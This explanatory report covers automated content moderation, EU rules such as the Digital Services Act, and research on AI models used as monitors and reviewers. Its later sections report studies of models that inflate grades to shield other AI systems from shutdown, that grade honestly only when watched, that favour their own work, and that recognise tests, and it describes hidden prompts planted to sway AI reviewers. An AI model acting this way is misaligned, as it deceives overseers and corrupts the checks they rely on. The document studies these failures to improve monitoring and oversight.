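The checkbox is easier to adapt. A company that refers a conversation to the police could record which messages a person read, just as Google recorded which of the 156 files an employee had opened. If an employee had read only the novelist's questions about the bomb and the guards, an officer would know from the record that nobody had checked the chapters. The form could also have a field for the police to report the outcome to the company, with a requirement that someone reconsider the account if the police found no crime.

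## Automated moderation on YouTube in 2020 and under European law

A person at Google looked at the San Francisco father's photographs and still got the case wrong. A year earlier, in March 2020, reviewers for Google's video site YouTube went home because of the pandemic, and YouTube let software remove many videos that no employee had watched. YouTube publishes figures on its removals and appeals every quarter, so outsiders could follow what happened.

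### YouTube's spring with few reviewers

YouTube's software normally flags videos for people to assess. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes how the company, with far fewer reviewers, chose to let the software remove more videos on its own, knowing that some of them would be harmless. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have left more harmful videos online.

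Tubefilter (2020) and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reported the results:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

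Software was the first to detect 95 percent of the videos YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

In September, YouTube began bringing more reviewers back. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that machines couldn't be as precise as people and that human decisions were "more nuanced in areas like hate speech, medical misinformation or harassment" (interview reposted by Low, 2020).

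The doubled success rate of appeals is good evidence that YouTube removed more harmless videos. The company had expected this and had deliberately accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety. But the software was flagging videos more readily while fewer people were checking its flags, and the figures don't show how much each change contributed. If YouTube had withdrawn its reviewers without having the software flag more readily, it might have removed fewer harmless videos and missed more harmful ones.

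The first quarter is also an imperfect baseline, because the reviewers went home before it ended. People may have uploaded different kinds of videos during lockdown. In June 2020, YouTube also stopped counting appeals about other actions, such as age restrictions, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

Creators appealed 2.7 percent of removals in the first quarter and 2.9 percent in the second, a surprisingly small increase if many more removals were wrong. One explanation is that YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes, penalties that can eventually get a channel removed, for videos that no person had reviewed. This was fair to creators, but it gave them less reason to appeal. The appeal rate may therefore have become a worse measure of error as errors became more common.

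The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4 percent of all removals. As with Anthropic's bans, appeals can't show how many removals were mistakes. If the unappealed removals had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would have been about 5.7 million mistakes.

The classifiers of 2020 were much weaker than current language models, so YouTube's error rates are a poor guide to how a reviewer model would perform today. The company's description of its ordinary process is more useful. In a normal quarter, people cleared millions of videos that the software had flagged, and their decisions helped train the software and check its accuracy. A company that replaces its reviewers with a model loses those corrections. Unless people keep rereading a sample, it also loses its best way to learn that the model is making mistakes.

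### What a platform owes the author of a removed post

YouTube published its 2020 figures voluntarily, but the EU's Digital Services Act now makes much of this reporting compulsory. If software on a large social network removes the novelist's bomb chapter as a threat of violence, the final text of the Act, published by the Council of the EU, gives him several ways to find out why and to object.

Under Article 17, the network must send the author a *statement of reasons* by the time it removes the chapter. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, which rule the chapter breaks and why, and how he can contest the decision. Where applicable, the network must also disclose whether software found the post and how it used software in making the decision. It must also send a statement if it closes an account or if it shows a post to fewer people, a change the author might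 otherwise never notice.

Article 17 doesn't require the network to name the model or its version, or to state how confident the model was. It therefore gives the novelist much of what he needs to argue about his chapter, but very little he can use to question the reviewer.

Platforms often leave out the explanation as well. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) used a language model to code 25 statements of reasons from 25 platforms, and checked the coding himself. In 18 of them, or 24 on a stricter reading, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. In the best statement, the platform explained that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it didn't use. In another, the compulsory field for the facts contained the word "VIDE", French for "empty".

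The sample is small, and 23 of the statements come from a single day. Brandes examined the public versions of the statements, and users may have received more detailed ones. But he had predicted that most statements would explain how the rule applied, and he found that most did not.

If the novelist objects, Article 20 gives him at least six months to complain to the network free of charge. The network must decide his complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. A person may still not read the chapter. A 2024 article on Verfassungsblog argues that the wording allows staff to supervise the system at a higher level without examining every complaint.

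Having people read all 165 million decisions that EU users have appealed to platforms would take more than eight million hours, at three minutes each. But if one employee can "supervise" 10,000 complaints a day by watching a dashboard, the novelist gains almost nothing from the rule. An auditor could check for this if platforms recorded which complaints a person actually opened.

Article 20 also covers people who reported a post and disagree with the platform's decision to leave it up. When an AI company's own classifier flags a private chat, no person has filed a report, so there is no one to contest a decision to dismiss the flag.

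### Disputes outside the company

The novelist can also take his case to an independent dispute body under Article 21. A national regulator certifies these bodies, and their members' pay may not depend on who wins. The service must be free or nearly free for users. If the novelist wins, the network pays the body's fees and his reasonable expenses. If he loses, he doesn't have to cover the network's costs unless he clearly acted in bad faith. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases.

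Its decision isn't binding. The network has to engage with the process in good faith but can refuse to restore the chapter, and the novelist can still go to court.

eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that outside dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms over one reporting period and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the disputes they resolved. The platforms' internal channels reversed 30 percent of appealed decisions. The outside bodies' independence probably explains part of the difference, but people who pursue a case this far may also have stronger cases. Even so, the 52 percent rate is a reason to doubt that internal appeals catch most mistakes.

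### How 99 percent accuracy can hide a useless system

Article 15 requires companies to publish moderation reports at least once a year that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Small companies are exempt. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in a new common format, which eight large social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025.

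Most of the platforms reported nearly perfect results. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100 percent but a *recall* (the share of rule-breaking items that the software catches) of 52 percent. For videos and other user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.92 percent, a precision of 86.35 percent and a recall of 0.15 percent.

YouTube's three figures can all be true at once. If the company used the standard definitions, they imply that about 1.1 percent of the items broke the rules:

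- Out of a million items, about 10,800 break the rules.
- The software catches 16 of them and wrongly flags two or three harmless items.
- It misses nearly all of the 10,800, but it is right about the other 989,000 or so.

Software that flagged nothing would have almost exactly the same accuracy. YouTube's moderation seems unlikely to be this bad, since its software found most of the videos the company removed in 2020. The company may have used "recall" to mean something else. It reported a recall of 99.96 percent for advertisements.

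Accuracy would be even less informative for a model that reviews conversations for threats. In the invented example of 100 million conversations a day with 100 real threats, a model that dismissed every conversation would be 99.9999 percent accurate. A useful report would have to include recall and explain how the company found the threats its software missed.

Very large platforms also have to break down these figures by language, because software that works well in English may work badly in Maltese. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke them down by country instead, and Pinterest did neither. X gave figures for seven of the EU's 24 official languages.

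### Billions of decisions in a public database

Under Article 24, platforms must send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls this "revolutionary" because earlier reports gave only totals for periods of six months or more. The public entry for the novelist's chapter would omit the chapter itself, so researchers could study the decision but couldn't judge whether it was right. The database also has no field for how to appeal, although the statement the novelist receives must include that information.

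In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* gave a total of 3.8 billion statements about moderation decisions for the previous 180 days. They came from 367 platforms, which had labeled 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated. The most common reason was "other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

The 43 percent is a poor measure of how platforms treat speech. *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, a website that summarizes the entries using the Commission's software, notes that a few marketplaces dominate the total. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

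Platforms label each decision "not automated", "partially automated" or "fully automated", according to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023). The label "partially automated" could apply whether a person carefully read a post that software had flagged or approved the software's decision in two seconds.

Platforms also use the labels inconsistently. Trujillo and colleagues compared the new reports with 630 million database entries for the same six months. TikTok labeled 91 percent of its decisions as fully automated. X labeled nearly all of its decisions as manual, even though it apparently made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labeled no database entries as fully automated.

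Even the number of decisions often differs. The following figures cover actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their rules:

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
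| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

Some of these gaps may come from different ways of counting, but a researcher who used only the database would miss more than 99 percent of the actions that YouTube reported. The Act also requires platforms to submit entries "without undue delay", but the median delay was 31 days at X and 18 at TikTok.

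*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in 1.58 billion entries from the months around the 2024 European elections. On average, platforms used a vague category, "scope of platform service", for 41 percent of their decisions, compared with 43 percent when the database was new. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any optional fields. In about 12,000 entries, TikTok reported acting on a post before it was published.

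Outsiders can find contradictions like these but can't tell which figure is correct, whereas an auditor with access to the company's systems could. Article 37 requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year.

### Which duties apply to chatbots

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which placed it in the most closely supervised group. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can answer users' queries, including by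 searching the web.

The designation does not give a banned ChatGPT user all the rights of the novelist whose post disappeared, because the Act imposes different duties on different kinds of service. A *hosting service* stores information at a user's request. An *online platform* also makes that information available to the public, which a private chat does not do.

| Duty | Services that have it | Does it cover a ban over a private chat? |
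|---|---|---|
| Yearly report with error rates (Article 15) | Nearly all except small companies | Probably, though only as part of the totals |
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services | Yes, if the chatbot is a hosting service |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | Online platforms | Probably not |
| Outside dispute body (Article 21) | Online platforms | Probably not |
| Entry in the public database (Article 24) | Online platforms | Probably not |
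| Yearly independent audit (Article 37) | The largest platforms and search engines | Unclear for ChatGPT |

Much therefore depends on whether ChatGPT is a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that it is, because it stores users' prompts and custom chatbots. They also argue that search engines in general are hosting services, though they acknowledge that legal scholars haven't agreed on this.

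Their reading seems reasonable for ChatGPT, which keeps users' old conversations so they can return to them. If they are right, OpenAI must explain a ban to an EU user whose contact details it knows. On its current moderation page, OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users of its reasons and "may" reassess a decision after an appeal.

Some of the platform duties could apply to custom chatbots. If the novelist had published a chatbot in OpenAI's public store and the company had removed it, he could argue that the store is an online platform and that he has a right to complain under Article 20. His argument would be much weaker for his private questions about the courthouse guards. An outside dispute body would probably have no power over a case about those questions, even if it agreed to cover chatbots.

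The audit may not cover the review of private chats either. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function are only part of its user base. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service, and may likewise limit its supervision of ChatGPT to search. However, OpenAI also has to assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be one of them. A system that reviews those chats would be less closely related to search than the chat function is.

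The designation could still help outsiders investigate. Approved researchers will be able to request data to study whether OpenAI's measures against serious risks to society are adequate. A team might ask how many flags about violence a model dismissed without a person reading them. OpenAI might not have to answer, but no researcher has a comparable legal route today.

Article 18 may matter more in a case like Tumbler Ridge than any right to an explanation. It requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This includes crimes that have already happened and crimes "likely to take place", even if they aren't imminent. The threshold appears lower than OpenAI's test of an "imminent and credible" risk. But the Article doesn't settle whether a company is "aware" of a threat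 that only a model has read, and a duty to warn in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits raises the same question.

### The right to a human decision under Article 22

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to a chatbot whether or not it is a platform. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract, but even then the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

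Losing a free chatbot account may not be significant enough, but losing a paid account that holds two years of work on a novel might be. An automated report to the police would be more likely to qualify than either. Courts would have to decide which bans qualify.

Article 22 may still apply when an employee has to click "approve". In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered the credit scores that the German company SCHUFA supplies to banks. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a reviewer model's recommendation could count as the decision if employees almost always follow it. A log of review times and disagreements with the model would then also be useful as legal evidence.

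### Logging under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an accountability trail. High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Brandes notes that the Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role.

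These logging duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, the duties start on August 2, 2028.

Even then, most systems that review flagged conversations probably won't have these duties. The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit, education and policing, but not content moderation or an AI company's detection of misuse. A model that closes thousands of accounts could therefore be exempt from the logging requirement that would apply to software that ranks job applicants.

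Review in storage that the customer controls might be an exception, because the list includes systems for monitoring and evaluating employees' behavior. If the insurance company used Safety Cases to judge its programmers, that use might qualify. Anthropic could reply that it supplies the system to detect misuse, not to evaluate staff. A system that assessed suspects for the police could also fall under the Act, but an AI company that reviews chats to enforce its own rules is not doing that.

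### More entries than explanations

The main criticism of the European database is that it collects a large volume of data but gives little insight. *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) describes a system of "automated transparency", in which platforms automatically upload their justifications for moderation decisions to a central database. A platform can comply with the format while submitting the same vague sentence for a large number of decisions.

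Several platforms had described special measures to protect the 2024 elections, but Tessa and colleagues found no meaningful change in the moderation those platforms reported. The platforms may have done little, their measures may not have led to removals, or they may have removed election material under labels too vague to identify it. Even with 1.58 billion entries, the researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right.

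The Commission has responded by standardizing the data. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says that the database and the companies' reports now use matching categories, so researchers can check one against the other at scale. This is an improvement, and Trujillo and colleagues relied on it for their comparison. But the comparison also revealed the 30 million YouTube actions with almost no matching entries, so common categories have made the contradictions easier to find but have not removed them.

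When platforms write detailed entries, researchers can use them to explain changes in moderation. On September 11, 2024, LinkedIn reported a sudden increase in moderated comments, which it labeled election misinformation. It had made almost all of the decisions manually, about 45 days after the comments were posted. Tessa and colleagues could therefore connect this increase with the elections, which they could not do for the other large peaks they examined.

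Better forms won't stop a company from falsifying them. Brandes wrote a record that falsely described a disputed decision as unanimous, and it passed all four of his automated checks. He also wrote a truthful record of a decision that misapplied its own rule. That record passed too, but a reader could find the mistake by comparing the evidence with the rule.

Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterward. He proposes comparing a decision record with records that the decision-maker didn't write. For a reviewer model that works on a customer's cloud storage, the cloud provider's access log could serve this purpose. If the model recorded that it read both evenings of a chat, but the provider logged that it fetched only one, an auditor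 can identify the false record without reading the conversation.

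## Tests of AI models as reviewers of other models

A cloud provider's log can show that a reviewer model fetched both evenings of the novelist's chat, but not whether the model judged them correctly. Testing that requires conversations for which the correct judgment is already known. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, assembled about 6,200 such conversations, in which an AI agent works for a user, and tested 17 ways of setting up a *monitor*. Much like a reviewer model, their monitors read a conversation as it unfolds and score how suspicious it looks.

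### What a monitor reads and what it judges

The conversations contain two kinds of misuse. In a *decomposition attack*, the user splits a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. The insurance company's three sessions might have been an example. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants a harmful instruction in an email or other content the agent reads.

The team allowed each monitor to flag up to 10 percent of harmless conversations, then measured how many harmful ones it caught. These are the results for four monitors, all running on Google's open model Gemma 4:

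| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Decomposition attacks caught | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| The whole conversation so far | The purpose of the requests taken together | 95.6% | Could not stay within the 10% limit |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's latest action | 94.3% | 99.7% |
| Passages that a separate step quotes from the conversation | How suspicious the passages are | 93.2% | 99.5% |

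How much of the conversation the monitor could see made the main difference in detecting decomposition attacks. The monitor missed 22 percent of them when it judged the agent's action from its latest message alone, and 6 percent when it saw the whole conversation.

For injections, the question put to the monitor mattered more. The harmless conversations also contained planted instructions, but the agent had ignored them. A monitor that judged the overall purpose of the text reacted to the instructions whether or not the agent had followed them, and even at its strictest setting it flagged 63 percent of the harmless conversations. When asked about the agent's actions instead, the monitor caught nearly all the harmful conversations.

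That approach, which looks for harmful actions by the AI, works better for reviewing agents than for detecting threats from users. If a user describes a planned attack and the chatbot declines to help, the chatbot has done nothing harmful, but the user's message still signals danger. A company that wants to catch both kinds of danger would have to ask its reviewer whether the AI acted harmfully and whether the user's messages are dangerous.

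The purpose of the review also determines what counts as a mistake. Pramod and colleagues made 1,644 altered copies of harmful conversations, in which the agent refuses partway through. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, most of the models they tried as monitors flagged 28 to 48 percent of the copies, even when judging only actions. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. A team looking for dangerous users might count many of them as correct, so a published error rate is hard to interpret unless the company explains whether it is looking for harmful actions by the agent or for dangerous users.

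### Timing, cost and the limits of the benchmark

The monitors were much worse at finding the point where a conversation became harmful. In decomposition attacks, monitors that judged actions placed their first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack only 33 to 50 percent of the time. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. Timing matters most for a system that interrupts the user, but a reviewer that reads the conversation afterward should also cite the right message, because the user will have to answer for that message in an appeal.

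Taking earlier messages into account requires much more computation if the monitor works while the conversation is going on. In a conversation of 72 messages of similar length, a monitor that reads each message once reads 72 messages' worth of text. One that rereads the whole conversation after each new message reads 2,628 messages' worth, about 36 times as much. Reading the conversation once, after it ends, avoids this extra computation, but the harm may already be done.

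Smaller models make monitoring cheaper. Monitors that read the whole conversation using a two-billion-parameter model still ranked a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one at least 90 percent of the time in the main test of decomposition attacks. But on injections, this figure fell from 98 percent with a 27-billion-parameter model to 81 percent with the small one, even when the monitor judged actions.

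These scores probably overstate the monitors' ability. In the invented example of 100 million conversations a day, a false positive rate of 10 percent would produce ten million wrongful flags daily. Such a monitor could work only after a stricter classifier had filtered the conversations, and the harmless ones that remained would be the confusing ones. A single Gemma model wrote the agent's side of every conversation in the benchmark. AI models also marked where the harm began in the decomposition attacks, and two of them chose the same message in 67.5 percent of the 40 conversations they both marked. Pramod and colleagues add that a good score is no evidence that a monitor would withstand someone trying to deceive it.

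### When two reviewers miss the same cases

A company can add a second reviewer to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each misses 10 percent of real threats. Out of 1,000 threats, the first reviewer misses 100. If the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those, and 1 percent of all threats get past both. If the second reviewer tends to make the same mistakes and misses 60 of the 100, 6 percent get past both.

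Models can share blind spots without any contact between them, and a model can favor text like its own unintentionally, so what people sometimes call collusion may not be deliberate. Deliberate coordination between models would defeat any check that relies on one of them to report another, so some checks must rely on people and on records that the models can't change.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the share of cases that two reviewers both get wrong like this:

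share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if they are independent. In the example, 0.01 + 0.09ρ = 0.06, so ρ is about 0.56.

Several studies have found that models' errors overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A company that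 chooses a second reviewer from a different company could therefore still get one that makes many of the same errors as the first.

Combining models by majority vote doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote didn't always select it.

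Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 amount to 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. The corresponding figure for people was between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the test. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings.

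In a small test on 46 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident when they gave the same wrong answer. A rule like Microsoft's, under which a person steps in when the automated review is not confident enough, could miss such errors even if two models reviewed each conversation.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families helps. They gave 15 open models true and false claims and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing across families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. That share rose slightly when they used another method to read the verdicts.

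The formula helps explain why the gain is so small. If each reviewer misses 10 percent of threats, both miss the same 4.2 percent at a correlation of 0.36 and 3.3 percent at a correlation of 0.26. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second reviewer misses only 5 percent of threats, both miss 2.9 percent. In this example, a more accurate second reviewer helps more than an unrelated one. But these studies used exam questions and short claims, so the correlation for flagged conversations could be quite different.

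Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. An auditor could ask a reviewer, in separate sessions, whether the novelist's chat breaks the rule on threats and whether it complies. This would expose a reviewer that answers yes to both questions, but not one that consistently mistakes fiction for a real threat.

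### Models that favor familiar text

A reviewer may be more lenient toward a model that resembles it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose answers tended to match their own, even after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71 percent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 percent of those from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model had done better on the same questions in multiple-choice form. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

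Shared blind spots probably explain part of this, since a judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it as correct. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, isolated the effect of authorship by having models rate the same action both in a fresh conversation and as something they had just done themselves.

All ten models tested were more lenient toward their own actions in at least some situations. When models rated code in a fresh conversation, they scored a working piece of code above a faulty one 99 percent of the time. This fell to 89 percent when they rated their code in the same reply they wrote it in. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve their own code after following a planted instruction to make it unsafe. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but as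 0 when it had just leaked them. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

A company can easily remedy the bias by opening a new session and presenting the conversation as text to review. Reviewers of users' chats normally work this way already. The bias is a bigger problem for an agent that checks its own work before acting.

Newer models may also be less biased. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more favorably when told that Claude wrote it. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed clear favoritism. But Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it was the author had little effect, even on models that were strongly biased when they had done the work themselves.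 A good result on Anthropic's test therefore doesn't rule out the stronger bias that models can show when reviewing their own work.

### Whether models report or shield each other

A model can also recognize another model's misconduct and not mention it. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put agents in teams and gave them coding tasks they could not complete honestly. In some teams, a scripted teammate announced in the group chat that it had cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned this in 90 to 97 percent of its final reports to the user, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 87 percent, and the other five models in 0 to 20 percent.

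This isn't good evidence that the other models were protecting their teammate. The instructions didn't ask the agents to report each other, GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the message, and most agents from those five models had cheated too. About as many agents reported the cheating when their team was told that a human auditor would read its chat (31 percent) as when it wasn't (29 percent). A company that wants its reviewer to report misconduct by AI systems should therefore ask for it explicitly.

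Training can also change how often models report problems. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes agents trained with rewards for their group's collective results. They generally continued to recognize unsafe situations, but their reports to humans declined during training in two of three scenarios, later recovering in one. One possible explanation is that the training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the group.

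Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reported on a study in which models asked to grade other AI systems inflated the scores of underperforming ones to keep them above the threshold for shutdown. Some graded accurately when they thought people were watching but changed the scores when they thought nobody was.

A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the same models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios. The models were more protective of a system if they had a good working history with it. But in tests of four models, they protected a human employee who faced dismissal about as much as an AI system that faced shutdown. This looks more like reluctance to give a bad grade with serious consequences than loyalty among machines. If so, a reviewer might also be lenient with users when it knows that a ban will follow.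 A company could test this by not telling the reviewer the consequences and checking whether its verdicts change.

### Conversations that contain instructions for the reviewer

The text under review may be written to influence the verdict. Techdirt's *Is Including Hidden AI Prompts In Academic Papers Gaming The Peer Review* (2025) discusses researchers who hid instructions in their papers for any AI system that reviewed them. A user who wants to avoid a ban or a police report has at least as strong a motive to influence an AI reviewer as an author who wants a good review. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) selected 45 studies from 863 works on the security of AI judges and found significant vulnerabilities, including ways to manipulate a judge's decision.

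One defense is to treat the conversation as data. The company can mark where the conversation begins and ends, and tell the reviewer that nothing inside it can change the task. It can also have the reviewer send a conversation to a person if any of the text appears to address the reviewer. These steps lower the risk but can't remove it.

The company should also give the reviewer only the powers it needs. A model that can only return a category and a severity can't close an account or open a stranger's chats, whatever instructions the text contains. If an agent needs the novelist's older conversations, it can have permission to read only that account. A successful manipulation can then still produce a wrong verdict, but it can't do further damage unless other software acts on the verdict automatically.

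For that reason, reading should be separate from acting. One model can read the conversation and fill in a form, while a person or a program with fixed rules decides what to do. What the reading step passes on also affects the result. Pramod and colleagues tried two monitors that split reading from deciding. The one in the table above, which passed on quotations, stayed within the limit on false alarms. The other passed on a summary, and it gave the highest possible suspicion score to about a quarter of the harmless conversations in the decomposition test. The researchers think the summary mostly primed the deciding step to find harm.

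Quotations can carry a planted instruction into the second step. Fixed fields block the instruction but lose the context. A company could use the fields for automatic steps and show the quotations only to a person. The injected instructions in the benchmark targeted the agent, not the monitor, so the high scores on them don't show which design is safest.

### A second model from another developer

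A reviewer from another developer can detect errors peculiar to the first model, but not errors that both models share. Ozer and colleagues used this check in their research. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, which come from different companies, separately classified 1,452 texts for a total of $26.23, or less than two cents per text. At that price, two models could read 100,000 flagged conversations for about $1,800.

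The larger drawback may be the loss of privacy, because another company would receive users' conversations. The first company can avoid this by running another developer's open model on its own servers. It should also hide the first verdict from the second model, so that the model doesn't just follow it.

The company then has to decide what to do when the models disagree. Suppose each model misses 10 percent of threats and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless conversations, and that both are wrong together on 6 percent of threats and 6 percent of harmless conversations. If one flag is enough to escalate a case, the pair misses 6 percent of threats and wrongly escalates 14 percent of harmless conversations. If both models have to flag it, the pair misses 14 percent of threats and wrongly escalates 6 percent of harmless conversations.

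Agreement rates can make a pair of reviewers look better than it is when the behavior they are looking for is rare. If two reviewers each flag one conversation in 1,000 but never the same one, they still agree on 99.8 percent of conversations. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Ozer and colleagues' two models agreed 93 percent of the time on whether an agent had described cheating as normal, but because such descriptions were rare, their kappa was only 0.52.

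### Blind human re-review

In a blind re-review, a person judges a sample of cases without seeing the model's verdict. This can reveal errors that all the models share, which a check of only the cases on which they disagree would miss. In Ozer and colleagues' study, one researcher settled the 85 cases on which the models disagreed, and another reread 252 texts without knowing the models' answers. The second researcher disagreed with the final classification in about 6 percent of cases for two of the three questions.

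Rereading 252 conversations at five minutes each would take a person 21 hours. That person can also be wrong, and a random sample will contain few threats when threats are rare. But a model that recognizes tests can't easily prepare for this check, because it reviews the real conversations before anyone chooses which ones to reread.

### Seeded test cases and models that recognize tests

A *seeded test case* is a conversation the company places in the review queue already knowing the right answer. Real threats are rare, but the company can choose how many to seed. If a reviewer catches all 300 seeded threats, its true miss rate for threats of that kind is probably below 1 percent. The company should also seed harmless conversations that look dangerous, such as chapters of crime novels, to measure how often the reviewer makes wrongful accusations.

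Someone has to write convincing test cases and replace them when they become too familiar. The system also has to stop a seeded threat from reaching the police without letting the reviewer know it is a test. The results cover only the kinds of mistakes the test writers thought of.

Seeded cases are the most vulnerable to a model that recognizes tests. Suppose a reviewer catches 95 percent of threats when it recognizes a test and 80 percent otherwise. If it recognizes half of the seeded cases, it scores 87.5 percent. If a newer version recognizes 90 percent of them, it scores 93.5 percent, even though it is no better at catching real threats.

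Models show signs of recognizing tests. *Section 4a*, another part of the outside summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that these signs were about 30 percent more common in Claude Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6, though mostly because of how the model phrased its refusals. A model that grades honestly only when it thinks people are watching would pass any seeded test it recognized. Prepared examples can mislead even without such behavior. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated prepared examples more reliably than actions they had just taken, so a reviewer that checks its own work needs to be tested on work it has just done.

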